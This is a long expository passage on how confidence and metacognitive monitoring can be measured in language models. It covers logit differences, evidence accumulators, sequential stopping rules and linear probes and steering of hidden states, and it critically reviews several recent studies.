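The logit difference, like a single merged FOK counter, hides how much evidence there is in total. Suppose a designer used two logits as the counters, with a threshold of 0.5. Values of 0.9 and 0.8 differ by 0.1, and so do values of 0.1 and 0. MGV prescribes a standard search in the first case, where there is plenty of evidence on both sides, and an intensive search in the second, where there is hardly any. A program that had only the difference couldn't tell which search to run.

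*Confidence* is the best fit, since the probability of an answer at least refers to that answer.

### What the logit difference represents

Even a rule that takes no input from the model can predict right answers. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) therefore went beyond prediction and tested whether the logit difference behaves like the internal evidence that a decision is based on.

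They used a model from neuroscience called statistical decision confidence. Suppose an observer has to say which of two patches has the higher contrast. The true difference is Δ, which is positive when the right-hand patch is higher. The observer has access only to a noisy version of it:

*d* = Δ + ε

where ε is the noise. The sign of *d* determines the choice. Confidence is the probability that this choice is correct given *d*, and it rises with the distance of *d* from zero. Anything that rises steadily with *d* therefore contains enough information, in principle, to compute that probability. If the logit difference is such a readout, it should have four signatures:

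1. The stronger the evidence for an answer, the more often the model chooses it.
2. The logit difference rises steadily with the evidence, and changes sign when the evidence does.
3. Among equally difficult items, a larger logit difference means a better chance of being right.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the logit difference rises when the model is right and falls when it is wrong.

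The fourth is called the folded X, after the shape of the two lines on a graph. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. When Δ is 0.5, the average distance of *d* from zero is 1.01 for correct choices and 0.64 for errors. When Δ is 2, the averages are 2.06 and 0.37. Errors at the higher strength occur only when the noise is large enough to overturn strong evidence, and *d* then usually lands just past zero.

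A network without sampling gives the same logits every time it processes the same image, so repeating a trial produces no noise. Kumaran and colleagues instead made many images that had the same Δ but differed in details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the pattern of speckles or the position of a shape.

In three visual tasks, the models judged which of two patches of visual noise had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered directly. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Flash, reasoned first and did only the contrast task. Its logit difference would have saturated once it had stated an answer, so the researchers cut off its reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for an answer there.

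On the contrast task, evidence strength alone predicted whether Qwen was right with an AUROC of 0.864, the logit difference alone with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. Adding the logit difference improved the prediction, so it reflected more than how hard each image was. The size of the logit difference also followed the folded X pattern, rising by 8.08 per unit of evidence when Qwen was right and falling by 1.11 when it was wrong.

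The other models gave similar results, except that Gemma 3's line for errors on the contrast task was flat instead of falling. The analysis excludes Gemma 4's results on circle size because the model was right only 51% of the time.

In that task, both Qwen and Gemma 3 were strongly biased against the answer "BELOW". When the circles were the same size, Qwen had about a 12.5% chance of giving that answer, according to a curve fitted to its choices. A logit difference can therefore be large because the model is biased towards a word, even when nothing in the picture supports that answer.

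The signatures also appeared in a memory test that asked which of two cities has the larger population, using pairs drawn from 5,000 cities with more than a million people. Qwen was right 61.8% of the time. Its logit difference rose with the evidence on correct answers, fell on errors, and predicted correctness among pairs with similar population ratios. Gemma 3 showed the folded X even more clearly. Yet the size of the logit difference separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 for both models. A signal can have all four signatures and still be a poor monitor, because the evidence behind it may be poor.

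The full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning. Qwen and Gemini answered questions about computer-generated scenes with varying amounts of blur, such as whether two groups had equal numbers of objects. Adding the logit difference to the amount of blur still improved predictions of correctness, raising AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072. The logit difference grew as the images became sharper when the models were right, but when they were wrong, it stayed roughly flat in three of the four analyses and rose slightly in the other.

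Kumaran and colleagues don't count this against their account. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so there is no Δ to plot, and the folded X is no longer a clear prediction. That is reasonable, but it means the account can be tested only on tasks simple enough for a researcher to specify the evidence. Most tasks that people would want a monitor for, such as solving a Countdown puzzle or repairing software, are not that simple.

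Even in the simple tasks, the signatures don't show whether the logit difference corresponds to the probability of being right or only to the strength of the evidence, regardless of its reliability. To find out, a researcher would have to vary reliability separately from strength, for instance by showing the same contrast difference in clear and grainy images. If the logit difference reflects only strength, a difference of 2 would mean a lower chance of being right on grainy images than on clear ones, and a temperature fitted to clear images would leave the model overconfident on grainy ones.

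For simple choices between two answers, the logit difference behaves like a readout of the evidence behind the decision. Qwen's later decisions about whether to withhold an answer also followed it closely.

### First-order and second-order confidence

A readout of decision evidence isn't necessarily a monitor, because that evidence has already determined the answer. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) distinguishes three ways confidence could relate to a decision.

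In a *first-order* model, the sign of one internal quantity determines the choice and its size determines the confidence. Confidence in a choice between two options can then never fall below 0.5, because evidence that favoured the other option would have changed the choice. The system can be unsure but can't conclude that it has just made a mistake, whereas people can, often within moments of pressing the wrong button.

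In a *postdecisional* model, more evidence arrives after the choice. Suppose the true state is either −1 or +1, with equal chances, and each sample of evidence has a standard deviation of 1. A first sample of +0.5 leads the observer to choose +1 with a confidence of 0.73. A second sample of −1.5 brings the total to −1.0 and lowers confidence in the original choice to 0.12, so the observer detects an error.

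In a *second-order* model, the decision and the confidence rest on separate but correlated samples of evidence. Fleming and Daw compare this to judging someone else's performance. A line judge who sees the ball from a different angle can estimate whether the umpire's call was right from her own view, the call itself, and what she knows about how good the umpire's view was. The call is informative because it reflects evidence she doesn't have. In this model, people use their own actions as evidence in the same way.

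The second-order model's three parameters are the noise in the decision sample, the noise in the confidence sample, and the correlation between them. If the noise is equal and the correlation is perfect, the model becomes the first-order one. If the confidence sample is much noisier, a person can make good decisions but be poor at judging how good they are. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, come close to this. They can discriminate between things they report not seeing, but are poor at judging whether they were right.

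The folded X doesn't show which model applies, because Fleming and Daw found that all three models produce it. Kumaran and colleagues limit their conclusion to the evidence in the logits and leave open whether language models also compute a separate, second-stage evaluation. Stated confidence may draw on such an evaluation, since a hidden state stored just after an answer predicts that confidence much better than token probabilities do.

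Confidence computed from the logit difference is first-order by construction. The formula uses the size of the difference, so it never gives less than 0.5. Randomly sampling a token can seem to be an exception, because it sometimes picks the less likely answer, say one with a probability of 0.12. A program could flag that choice as a probable error, but the error would come from the sampling, not from the model's assessment of the evidence.

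Code that reads the logit difference, rescales it and passes it to a stopping rule can still be useful. It meets the definition of an explicit monitor because it is an identifiable part whose output estimates success. But it has no independent evidence about whether the answer is correct, so misleading evidence that produces a wrong answer also produces high confidence in that answer. The code also can't pass the test of removal. Disabling it leaves the model's answers unchanged, but the same is true of anything attached to the model from outside. The logit difference itself can't be removed from the network without losing the choice, because its sign determines which option the model chooses.

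## Evidence accumulators

An evidence accumulator adds up evidence as it arrives and triggers a decision when the total reaches a bound. A monitor can use this running total to take the history of a model's work into account, whereas an entropy or logit reading describes only one moment. History is the main difference between a hopeless search and one that has just begun.

### Three ways to add up evidence

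The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, decides between two hypotheses without fixing the number of observations in advance. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% of the time or 30% of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. A head is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Ratios from successive flips are multiplied, so their natural logarithms can be added. Each head adds 0.85 to a running total and each tail subtracts 0.85. Being 95% sure of either hypothesis requires odds of 95 to 5, or a total of +2.94 or −2.94. A lead of three gives 2.54 and a lead of four gives 3.39, so the test stops when heads or tails is ahead by four.

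The sequential test takes about nine flips on average and gives the wrong answer 3.3% of the time. A test with a fixed number of flips needs 19 to be as accurate. The sequential test needs fewer because it stops early when the evidence is one-sided.

The *drift-diffusion model* is a continuous version, which psychologists use to explain the speed and accuracy of simple choices. The total drifts towards the correct bound at a constant average rate while noise pushes it up and down, and the person chooses when it reaches either bound. If the drift is 0.1 per time step, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the bounds are at +10 and −10, the choice is right 88% of the time and takes 76 steps on average. Moving the bounds to +20 and −20 raises accuracy to 98% but takes 193 steps. The drift rate represents the quality of the evidence and the distance to the bounds represents caution, so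 the model can explain why people make more mistakes when they hurry.

In a *race model*, each option has its own counter, and the first to reach its bound wins. A race to four heads or four tails always ends within seven flips, but it can end on weak evidence. It stops at four heads even if three tails have also come up, when the 70% coin is only 70% likely. With no tails, that coin would be 97% likely.

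### What the FOK counters leave open

FOK⁺ collects evidence that an item is in memory, and FOK⁻ collects evidence that it isn't. They resemble racing counters, except that neither has its own bound. The MGV retrieval algorithm compares their sum with a threshold and then checks which is larger. If each piece of evidence added 1 to one of the counters, a threshold on the sum would fix the number of pieces in advance, so the algorithm would lose the advantage of a sequential test.

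A programmer would also need to know where each increment comes from. Oh and Gobet describe the counters as accumulating evidence, but their main algorithm recalculates both counters in every cycle from the question, the previous answer and any knowledge the system has recalled, without using the counters' old values. Evidence therefore accumulates only if the undefined functions *feel* and *assess* do the adding, or if the recalled knowledge includes the earlier evidence.

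The unit of evidence is missing too. In the coin test, a head has a value of 0.85, calculated from how likely heads are under each hypothesis. To give a similar value to the impression that a city's name starts with O, we would need to know how often people have such an impression when they know the name and when they don't. If the figures were 60% and 20%, the value would be log 3, or 1.10. Without figures like these, the impression can't be meaningfully added to a sense that the question looks familiar, because the two have no common unit.

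Finally, the coin test's bound of 2.94 follows from choosing a 5% error rate, but MGV's thresholds don't correspond to any particular error rate or trade-off.

### When to give up on a memory

Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall*, supply a unit and derive a bound for human memory. They model recall as progress that changes in steps of a tenth of a second. Each step adds a random amount whose average, *v*, is the strength of the memory, and the person recalls the word when progress reaches 1. This is the object level. The meta level has access to the progress and the time spent, but not to *v*, so it has to estimate *v*:

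estimate = (progress/σ² + *m*/*s*²) / (*t*/σ² + 1/*s*²)

Here σ is the noise in each step, *t* is the number of steps so far, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of memory strengths in general. Without prior expectations, the estimate is progress divided by time. Callaway and colleagues treat this changing estimate as the feeling of knowing.

Suppose progress has reached 0.3. If this took half a second, the estimated rate of progress, using the values fitted to people's behaviour, is 0.054 per step, which puts the word about 13 steps away. If it took two seconds, the estimate is 0.015 per step and the word is about 48 steps away. Each step of searching costs about 0.024 cents in the fitted model, so the expected cost of finishing is 0.3 cents in the first case and 1.2 cents in the second. The reward for a correct answer is 3 cents.

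The system should continue as long as the expected benefit of searching is greater than the cost. This is hard to compute because the chance of eventually recalling the word depends on how long the system will keep searching, which depends on its later decisions about whether to continue. Callaway and colleagues solve the problem backwards from the 15-second time limit, where an unfinished search is worth nothing. They work out the best decision one step before the limit, then the step before that, and so on to the beginning. The solution is a lower boundary that changes over time, and the system gives up whenever progress falls below it. Finding the boundary takes a lot of computation, but the system then needs only one comparison per step.

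The model predicts that people will recall strong memories faster but take longer to give up on them. They would recall strong memories faster even without monitoring, because a strong memory reaches the bound sooner. The model predicts slower giving up only because it includes monitoring, which soon detects poor progress when a memory is very weak but receives ambiguous evidence when it is borderline.

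To test this, Callaway and colleagues showed people 40 images, each paired with a word, and tested them twice on every pair. In a final round, people earned money for correct answers and for speed, lost money for wrong answers, and could skip a word without penalty. The 506 people in the analysis recalled words they had got right in both earlier tests about a second faster than words they had missed in both, but took about 0.4 seconds longer to skip the words they had got right. The earlier tests matter because people who report a strong feeling of knowing after a long search may be inferring it from the length of the search.

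Callaway and colleagues also removed the monitor from the model, so that it stopped at random times. Without the monitor, no choice of parameters made the model slower to skip the words that people had recalled before. This kind of test would support a claim about a monitor in an AI system, although here they applied it to a model of people, not to people themselves.

In a second experiment, 501 people saw two cues, one at a time, and could answer either. The model used the same search parameters as in the first experiment. As it predicted, people spent more time on the cue whose word they knew better, and switched sooner when they knew the other cue's word better.

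The numerical fit is only moderate. Among words that people had recalled in one of the two earlier tests, the model recalled 67% and people recalled 56%. The analysis also leaves out wrong answers, because the model has no competing memories that could produce them. The biggest simplification is that the monitor reads true progress without error. Callaway and colleagues made this assumption so that the problem could be solved, and point out that real feelings of knowing have other sources. For example, showing people words from a question beforehand makes them more confident that they know the answer without helping them recall it.

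Bénon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The online metacognitive control of decisions*, apply similar reasoning to difficult decisions, weighing the benefit of confidence against the mental effort required. Using Callaway and colleagues' model in a language model would need a measure of progress, but a chain of reasoning has none that reaches 1 when the answer is found.

### Betting on a chain of reasoning

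Lee and colleagues use signs that the answer is settling instead. Their program runs two accumulators while a model reasons, one for committing to the current answer and one for abandoning the attempt. It works as follows:

1. The program splits the reasoning into chunks at blank lines. After each chunk it makes the model give an answer, records it, and then lets the reasoning continue as if nothing had been added.
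2. It computes a signal between 0 and 1. The most successful one is *answer stability*, the number of chunks in a row that have produced the same answer, capped at eight and divided by eight. The program smooths the signal to reduce noise.
3. For the commit stream, the increment is the signal minus its own slow-moving average.
4. For the abstain stream, the increment is +1 if the signal has fallen since the last chunk, −1 if it has risen, and 0 if it hasn't changed.
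5. Each stream's total, called its *wealth*, starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor that depends on the increment.

The wealth after *t* chunks is

(1 + λ₁φ₁) × (1 + λ₂φ₂) × … × (1 + λₜφₜ)

where φ is the increment and λ is the size of the bet. The name comes from a gambler who stakes a fraction λ of their money on each round. If the increments tend to be positive, the gambler grows rich, and the program treats this as evidence of a real trend. If commit wealth reaches its bound first, the program returns the current answer. If abstain wealth does, the program hands the problem to a fallback, which could be a stronger model. If neither does, the reasoning runs to its full budget.

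*Ville's inequality* (1939) determines the bound. If the gambler starts with £1 and never gets favourable odds, no betting strategy can raise the expected final amount above £1. If the gambler stops on reaching £20, and the chance of this is *p*, those wins contribute £20 × *p* to the expected amount, so *p* can't be more than 1/20. A bound of 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long the game lasts.

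An ordinary 5% test doesn't have this property. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. A monitor that ran such a test after every chunk of a long chain of reasoning would face the same problem.

With the bet fixed at 0.5 and the bound at 20, a commit increment of 0.2 multiplies wealth by 1.1. Wealth is 19.2 after 31 such chunks and 21.1 after 32, so the program commits at the 32nd. An abstain increment of 1 multiplies wealth by 1.5, giving 17.1 after seven chunks and 25.6 after eight, so the program abandons the attempt at the eighth.

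In the actual method, the size of each bet depends on the earlier increments. It starts at zero and can't exceed 0.5, so the same increments would need 34 and 9 chunks. Taking logarithms turns the wealth into a running total with a bound of log 20, or 3.0. The two streams are then racing counters with a unit, a source for each increment and a bound, all of which MGV lacks. The surrounding program also enforces the result, so the model can't ignore it the way agents sometimes ignore their own accumulated judgements.

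### How well the bets pay off

Lee and colleagues tested the method on two Qwen3 models and a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using four sets of mathematics problems. They compared it with Conformal Thinking, an existing method that sets its stopping thresholds from 50 calibration examples for each combination of model and dataset. Both methods could commit early or abandon an attempt. Within half of the full token budget, accuracy was as follows:

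| Signal | Two accumulators, no calibration | Conformal Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stability | 0.574 | 0.415 |
| Entropy of the answer's first token | 0.444 | 0.441 |
| Confidence (token probabilities in the chunk) | 0.364 | 0.357 |

Accuracy was 0.726 with the whole budget. The accumulators barely beat the calibrated thresholds when the signal was entropy or confidence, so the choice of signal matters as much as the method of accumulation.

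The commit stream grows when a signal rises above its slow average. Confidence and entropy tend to level off once the reasoning is on track, so their increments shrink to nearly zero as the slow average catches up. A fixed threshold works well for a signal that stays high. Answer stability suits the accumulator better because it keeps rising while the same answer repeats.

The accumulator also leads in the table partly because Conformal Thinking has trouble with abandoning attempts. When both methods could only commit early, the accumulator scored 0.567 with answer stability and the best calibrated rule scored 0.545. The accumulator's more distinctive advantage is that the same settings work on a new model or dataset, whereas thresholds calibrated for Qwen3-8B on one set of problems did considerably worse elsewhere.

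Lee and colleagues estimate that making the model answer after every chunk adds 43% to 83% to the computation of the original reasoning. When they compared methods by total computation, accuracy within half the budget was 0.478 with answer stability and 0.435 with cutting off the reasoning. A designer might reduce the overhead by checking less often, but would then detect changes later.

The abstain stream also fails to detect a search in which no answer ever settles, because it responds only to falls in stability. Suppose a model working on an impossible Countdown puzzle gives a different answer after every chunk. Stability then stays at its minimum of 1/8 from the beginning, so the abstain wealth stays at 1. The model would then use its whole budget, as often happened under Wang and colleagues' entropy rule on questions the model couldn't solve.

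### A guarantee about the signal

At a 5% level, Ville's inequality limits the chance that commit wealth ever reaches the bound to at most 5%, provided the signal has no tendency to rise above its slow average. It doesn't limit the share of early answers that are wrong. When a model settles more and more firmly on a wrong answer, the signal does rise, so the accumulator correctly detects the trend but the guarantee doesn't apply.

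At a 10% level, 26% of runs committed to a wrong answer when the full reasoning would have produced the right one. At a 1% level, the figure was 13%. Both figures exclude problems the model would have got wrong anyway. Lowering the level makes these errors rarer, but users can't treat the level as an error rate. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a separate calibration step where the error rate has to stay below a limit.

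Even the guarantee about the signal is weaker in practice, because a slow average lags behind a drifting signal, which makes positive increments likely without any sudden change. Lee and colleagues therefore derive a looser limit, equal to the level multiplied by the expected final wealth. They measured this wealth at 158 to 1,118 for the commit stream. At a 1% level, the limit is then between 1.58 and 11.18, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

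Any accumulator has this weakness if its evidence is only indirectly related to success. Wald's test controls the error rate because it assumes that the probability of each observation under each hypothesis is known. Nobody knows how likely a rise in answer stability is when the current answer is right, or when it is wrong. Those probabilities would also differ between models and tasks. A designer could estimate them from graded examples, but the method would then need the calibration it was designed to avoid.

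### Stopping when enough answers agree

The assumptions behind a sequential test hold better when a program samples complete answers to the same question, because the samples are independent. Many systems generate a fixed number of answers and return the most common one. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) instead proposes to stop sampling once the most common answer is sufficiently certain.

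With only two possible answers, the method reduces to the coin test. If the model gives its favourite answer with probability *p*, and the program may misidentify that answer with probability δ, it stops when one answer leads by at least

log((1 − δ)/δ) / log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

rounded up to a whole number. For δ = 0.05, the required lead is two when *p* is 0.9, four when *p* is 0.7, and 15 when *p* is 0.55. The program has to know roughly how concentrated the answers are, which it can estimate from the model's answers to similar questions. It doesn't need to know which answer is the favourite.

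The calculation becomes much harder with more answers, because an exact one must consider every way of matching the answers seen so far to positions in the model's ranking, and the number of ways grows factorially. Huang and colleagues track only three counts: the top answer, the runner-up, and all the others combined. They prove that this method needs no more samples than the exact calculation in the limit as the required certainty approaches 100%. Tracking only the top answer and the total of the others can require more samples when it is uncertain how concentrated the answers are.

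The procedure finds the answer the model gives most often, which may be wrong. Like semantic entropy, it misses consistent errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, that answer will usually have the required lead of two after only two samples.

### Whether language models keep a running total

All the accumulators described so far are in the surrounding program. A designer might instead leave the adding to the model, since it has the whole text in its input. *Counting on Thinking*, by Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), tests whether models can do this in a very simple case. A model receives one letter per turn and must say at the end which of two letters appeared more often. The best method is to add 1 for one letter and subtract 1 for the other. A typical trial had 40 letters, 22 of one and 18 of the other.

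Xue and colleagues estimated how much the letter at each position in the sequence shifted the final answer. A running count would weight every position equally. Across seven models, answers given without reasoning depended mostly on the last few letters, with a small extra weight on the first and little on the middle. On average, the models gave the correct letter a probability near chance.

With written reasoning, the weights became nearly equal and performance improved. In the transcripts that Xue and colleagues examined, the model copied out the letters, counted them again and wrote down intermediate totals, which it then used to produce the answer. The number of reasoning tokens grew with the number of letters. The models seem to have constructed the count after the fact instead of reading out one they already had.

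Xue and colleagues didn't look for a count in the models' hidden states, so they acknowledge that one could exist there without being used in the direct answer. They cite other work in which a language model tracked the number of characters in a line to predict where the line would break, so networks can learn to keep some totals. The seven models were also fairly small, using at most 12 billion parameters per token, and larger ones might do better.

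In another experiment, the models played ten games in one conversation and were told after each one whether they had been right. With practice, they became more confident and less accurate, and the last letter influenced them even more.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on a task that requires both collecting and adding up evidence. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. After pressing buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, the player names the biased one. A red result adds log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, to the evidence for the button that produced it, and a green result subtracts 1.61, so one green outweighs two reds.

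The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games, and people succeeded in about 61%. Guiomar and colleagues split the shortfall into the part due to poor choices of what to press and the part due to poor use of the results:

| | Lost through choice of buttons | Lost through use of the results |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

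Extended reasoning reduced the second loss by an average of 10.9 points but the first by only 3.0. Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a memory parameter, which is zero if a player weights all the evidence equally, positive if old evidence fades, and negative if early evidence dominates. Extended reasoning generally moved this parameter closer to zero. It also raised the chance that the button GPT-5 chose after 15 rounds was the biased one, from 52% to 80%.

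Reasoning models can therefore add up evidence very well, sometimes better than people, but they are less good at using the running total to decide what to examine next. A monitor needs both skills, because it has to direct the search as well as judge it at the end.

There are some signs of a corresponding internal change. In one game played by the open model gpt-oss-20b, the evidence favoured button C at first, then A from around round 11. With high reasoning effort, the model's hidden states moved from a region associated with choosing C to one associated with choosing A, but with low effort they stayed near C. However, Guiomar and colleagues measured these states at the last few tokens of the written reasoning, so the results may reflect what the model had just written.

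The evidence in these two studies, letters and buttons, comes from outside the model, so neither study tests whether a model accumulates evidence about its own progress. If the same pattern applies there, a model that doesn't write down its failed attempts will probably judge a search mostly by the latest ones. Keeping a tally of failed attempts in the text or in the surrounding program looks safer than relying on the network to maintain it.

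### Human confidence continues after the choice

An accumulator that makes a decision can also supply confidence in it, since its final total shows how strong the evidence was. That confidence would be first-order, with no separate monitor. In *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, Balsdon, Mamassian and Wyart (2021) found that people's confidence doesn't work quite this way.

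Researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 people as they watched sequences of tilted striped patches, drawn from one of two overlapping categories. In one task, people answered as soon as they felt ready. In another, they saw the same sequences again but had to wait for a signal before answering. The signal came after fewer patches than they had previously needed, about the same number, or at least four more.

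Seeing two fewer patches made people less accurate, but seeing four or more extra ones didn't significantly help. The best explanation was that they had silently made up their minds and stopped using new evidence for the choice. The last four patches still affected how confident they were. In the model that best fitted the results, only the choice had a bound. Choice and confidence were based on the same noisy impressions of the patches, but confidence had additional noise and weighted early and late evidence differently.

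The recordings showed a similar separation between choice and confidence. One pattern of activity followed the evidence for the choice and weakened once people had decided. Another, which the researchers traced to the superior parietal and orbitofrontal cortices, followed the evidence for confidence and continued after the decision. The separation is only partial, because a misleading impression of a patch distorts both the choice and the confidence in it.

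Later evidence can therefore reveal an error, as in Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model. Lee and colleagues' accumulators can't detect errors this way because reasoning stops at the commit bound, so no later evidence arrives. A program could instead form a provisional answer at the bound, keep a second total running for a few more chunks, and withdraw the answer if the second total turned against it. This would save fewer tokens, and the extra chunks would help only if they contained new evidence rather than repetitions of the answer.

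## Reading monitoring signals from hidden states

Accumulators add up answers and token probabilities, which a model produces at the end of a long computation. A researcher can also read the hidden states along the way by training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a chosen property in them. A monitor's probe would detect whether the model is right or is about to be.

### How a linear probe works

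Building a probe for correctness takes four steps:

1. The researcher gives the model a large set of questions and saves one hidden state for each, always from the same layer and the same position, such as the last token of the question.
2. The researcher grades the answers and labels each state 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. A fitting program chooses one weight for each number in the state, plus a constant, so that the formula below gives the labels the highest possible probability.
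4. For a new question, the program applies the formula to the new hidden state.

probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. To compute *w*·*h*, the program multiplies each number in the state by its weight and adds the results.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. Three right answers gave the states (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3), and three wrong ones gave (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). Neither number alone separates the groups, but the first minus the second is always +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Fitting the probe might give weights of 2 and −2 and a constant of 0. The probe then assigns the right answers a 0.88 probability of being right and the wrong ones 0.12. For a new state of (2.5, 2.2), *w*·*h* is 5.0 − 4.4 = 0.6, which gives a probability of 0.65.

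The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe responds only to movement along it. For a state with 5,000 numbers, the probe needs only 5,000 multiplications, while the network does billions for every token.

Having so many weights can also make a probe's fit misleading. A linear probe can almost always separate 400 states of 5,000 numbers each perfectly, even if the labels come from coin tosses. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on states it wasn't fitted to.

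Where a probe reads the hidden state limits what it can predict. A model computes the same hidden state each time it processes the same question, so a probe at the end of the question gives every attempt the same score. At best, it predicts how often the model gets that question right. Only a probe that reads the hidden state during or after the answer can distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

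A probe may score well only because it detects how hard the topic is for the model. Comparing questions on the same topic would reveal this. Comparing attempts at the same question would too, if the probe reads a later position.

Miao and Ungar found that hidden states contain information about correctness, as did Phillips and colleagues. But Farquhar and colleagues' classifier did no better on average than ordinary entropy.

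### Present, readable or used

A successful probe can support three different claims. The weakest is that information is *present*, meaning that someone could in principle work out the property from the hidden state. This is often trivially true. For example, a state that encodes two long numbers contains enough information to determine their product, even if the model hasn't multiplied them.

A stronger claim is that an outside reader can *extract* the information. A linear probe that works on new examples establishes this, because the probe itself does very little computation.

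The strongest claim is that the model itself *uses* the information, for instance by checking its work when the signal is low. The model has its own monitor only if this is true. Otherwise, the monitor is the probe and whatever program acts on its output. That setup may be all an engineer needs, but it isn't evidence that the model was already monitoring itself.

To test for use, a researcher can change the hidden state and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Steering* adds a multiple of the probe's direction:

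new state = *h* + α × *ŵ*

where *ŵ* is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and α is the strength. In the two-number example, steering with α = 1 moves (2.5, 2.2) to about (3.21, 1.49) and raises the probe's estimate from 0.65 to 0.97. *Ablation* removes the direction instead. It moves the state to (2.35, 2.35), where the estimate is 0.5. The probe's output changes by construction in both cases, so the informative result is what the model does next.

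### Six directions in Qwen3

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used probing and steering. They looked for six "functional metacognitive states": awareness of being evaluated, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, computational effort, the expertise of the audience, and intentionality (sticking to the task or exploring). For each state, they wrote two contrasting instructions and placed each before the same 200 questions. For self-assessed capability, they told the model in one version that it was a mathematical expert, and in the other that it was a small model that often makes mistakes. They then tested whether a probe could identify, from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which version the prompt contained.

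The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Self-assessed capability | Perceived risk | Audience expertise | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout (109B) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

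Accuracy rose with size in the Qwen family, but Llama 4 Scout did worse than a Qwen model with about an eighth as many parameters. The Llama figures may be unreliable, though, because all six accuracies are multiples of one seventh. This would happen if the test set had only seven prompts, but the described method implies 80.

The best layer also varied. In the smallest model, accuracy stayed between 0.45 and 0.71 at every depth, with no clear peak. Most probes for the 14-billion-parameter model peaked at layers 4 to 6 of 40, but the one for audience expertise peaked at layer 18. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the probe for effort was perfect from the first layer, while the one for audience expertise rose from 0.64 at the first layer to 0.99 at layer 31.

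These probes may be detecting only the wording of the prompt. The labels record which instruction the researchers inserted, so a text search for the word "expert" could do as well as the best probe for self-assessed capability. Perfect accuracy at the first layer, where the network has done little processing, fits this explanation well.

Li and colleagues answer that the probes also worked on a new set of short factual questions, averaging 81% accuracy across the Qwen models. But they put the same instructions in front of the new questions, so the result rules out only probes that depended on the original questions, not probes that detected the wording of the instructions.

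They also point out that the six directions are almost at right angles. This is weak evidence for six separate states, because two random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.01. A more convincing test would leave out the instructions and check whether the reading for self-assessed capability is higher before questions the model then answers correctly.

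### What steering changed

Steering had some large effects. Moving the 14-billion-parameter model along the capability direction raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, from 25% to 44%. Moving the 30-billion-parameter model along the effort direction shortened its replies by 28% while its accuracy rose from 81% to 88%.

The accuracy gains are probably based on very few questions. The four percentages match 4, 7, 13 and 14 right answers out of 16, and Li and colleagues used 16 questions in a later steering test. If they also used 16 here, the gains are three extra right answers in one case and one in the other, which could easily be luck. In the later test, they steered along all six directions at once, and five of six behavioural scores moved as predicted in the 30-billion-parameter model. If each score were equally likely to go up or down, at least five would move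 as predicted 11% of the time. They also tested five models, which made a good result in at least one of them more likely by chance.

The direction for awareness of being evaluated made two of the models more informal, the opposite of the expected effect. The direction for audience expertise had almost no effect, though the probe detected audience expertise almost perfectly in the larger models. Li and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the audience without acting on it.

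Their own examples contradict this. The largest model wrote 5,927 tokens full of technical terms when asked to explain a Martian meteorite for a PhD researcher, but 784 tokens, with a comparison to a cookie, when asked to explain it for a five-year-old. The model clearly uses information about its audience. The steering test shows only that pushing the hidden state by that amount, along that direction and at that layer, doesn't change how the model writes. The network may use the information through a different direction from the one that works for reading it, so a failed steering test is weak evidence that the information is unused.

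### Showing a model its own activity

Asking a model to report on its own hidden states tests more directly whether it can monitor them. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) motivate their test with an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Other researchers had found that the network used several mechanisms, including one for sums near 92, but when asked how it got the answer, the model described steps that didn't match them. Its description of another calculation was accurate.

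Ji-An and colleagues adapted *neurofeedback*, a technique in which people see a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. For example, someone afraid of spiders might look at pictures of spiders and try to lower a displayed fear score computed from their brain scan.

For a language model, the researchers first chose a direction in the hidden states at one layer. One method was to fit a probe that separated descriptions of moral behaviour from descriptions of immoral behaviour. The other was principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each successive component accounts for smaller differences between sentences, and most components have no obvious meaning.

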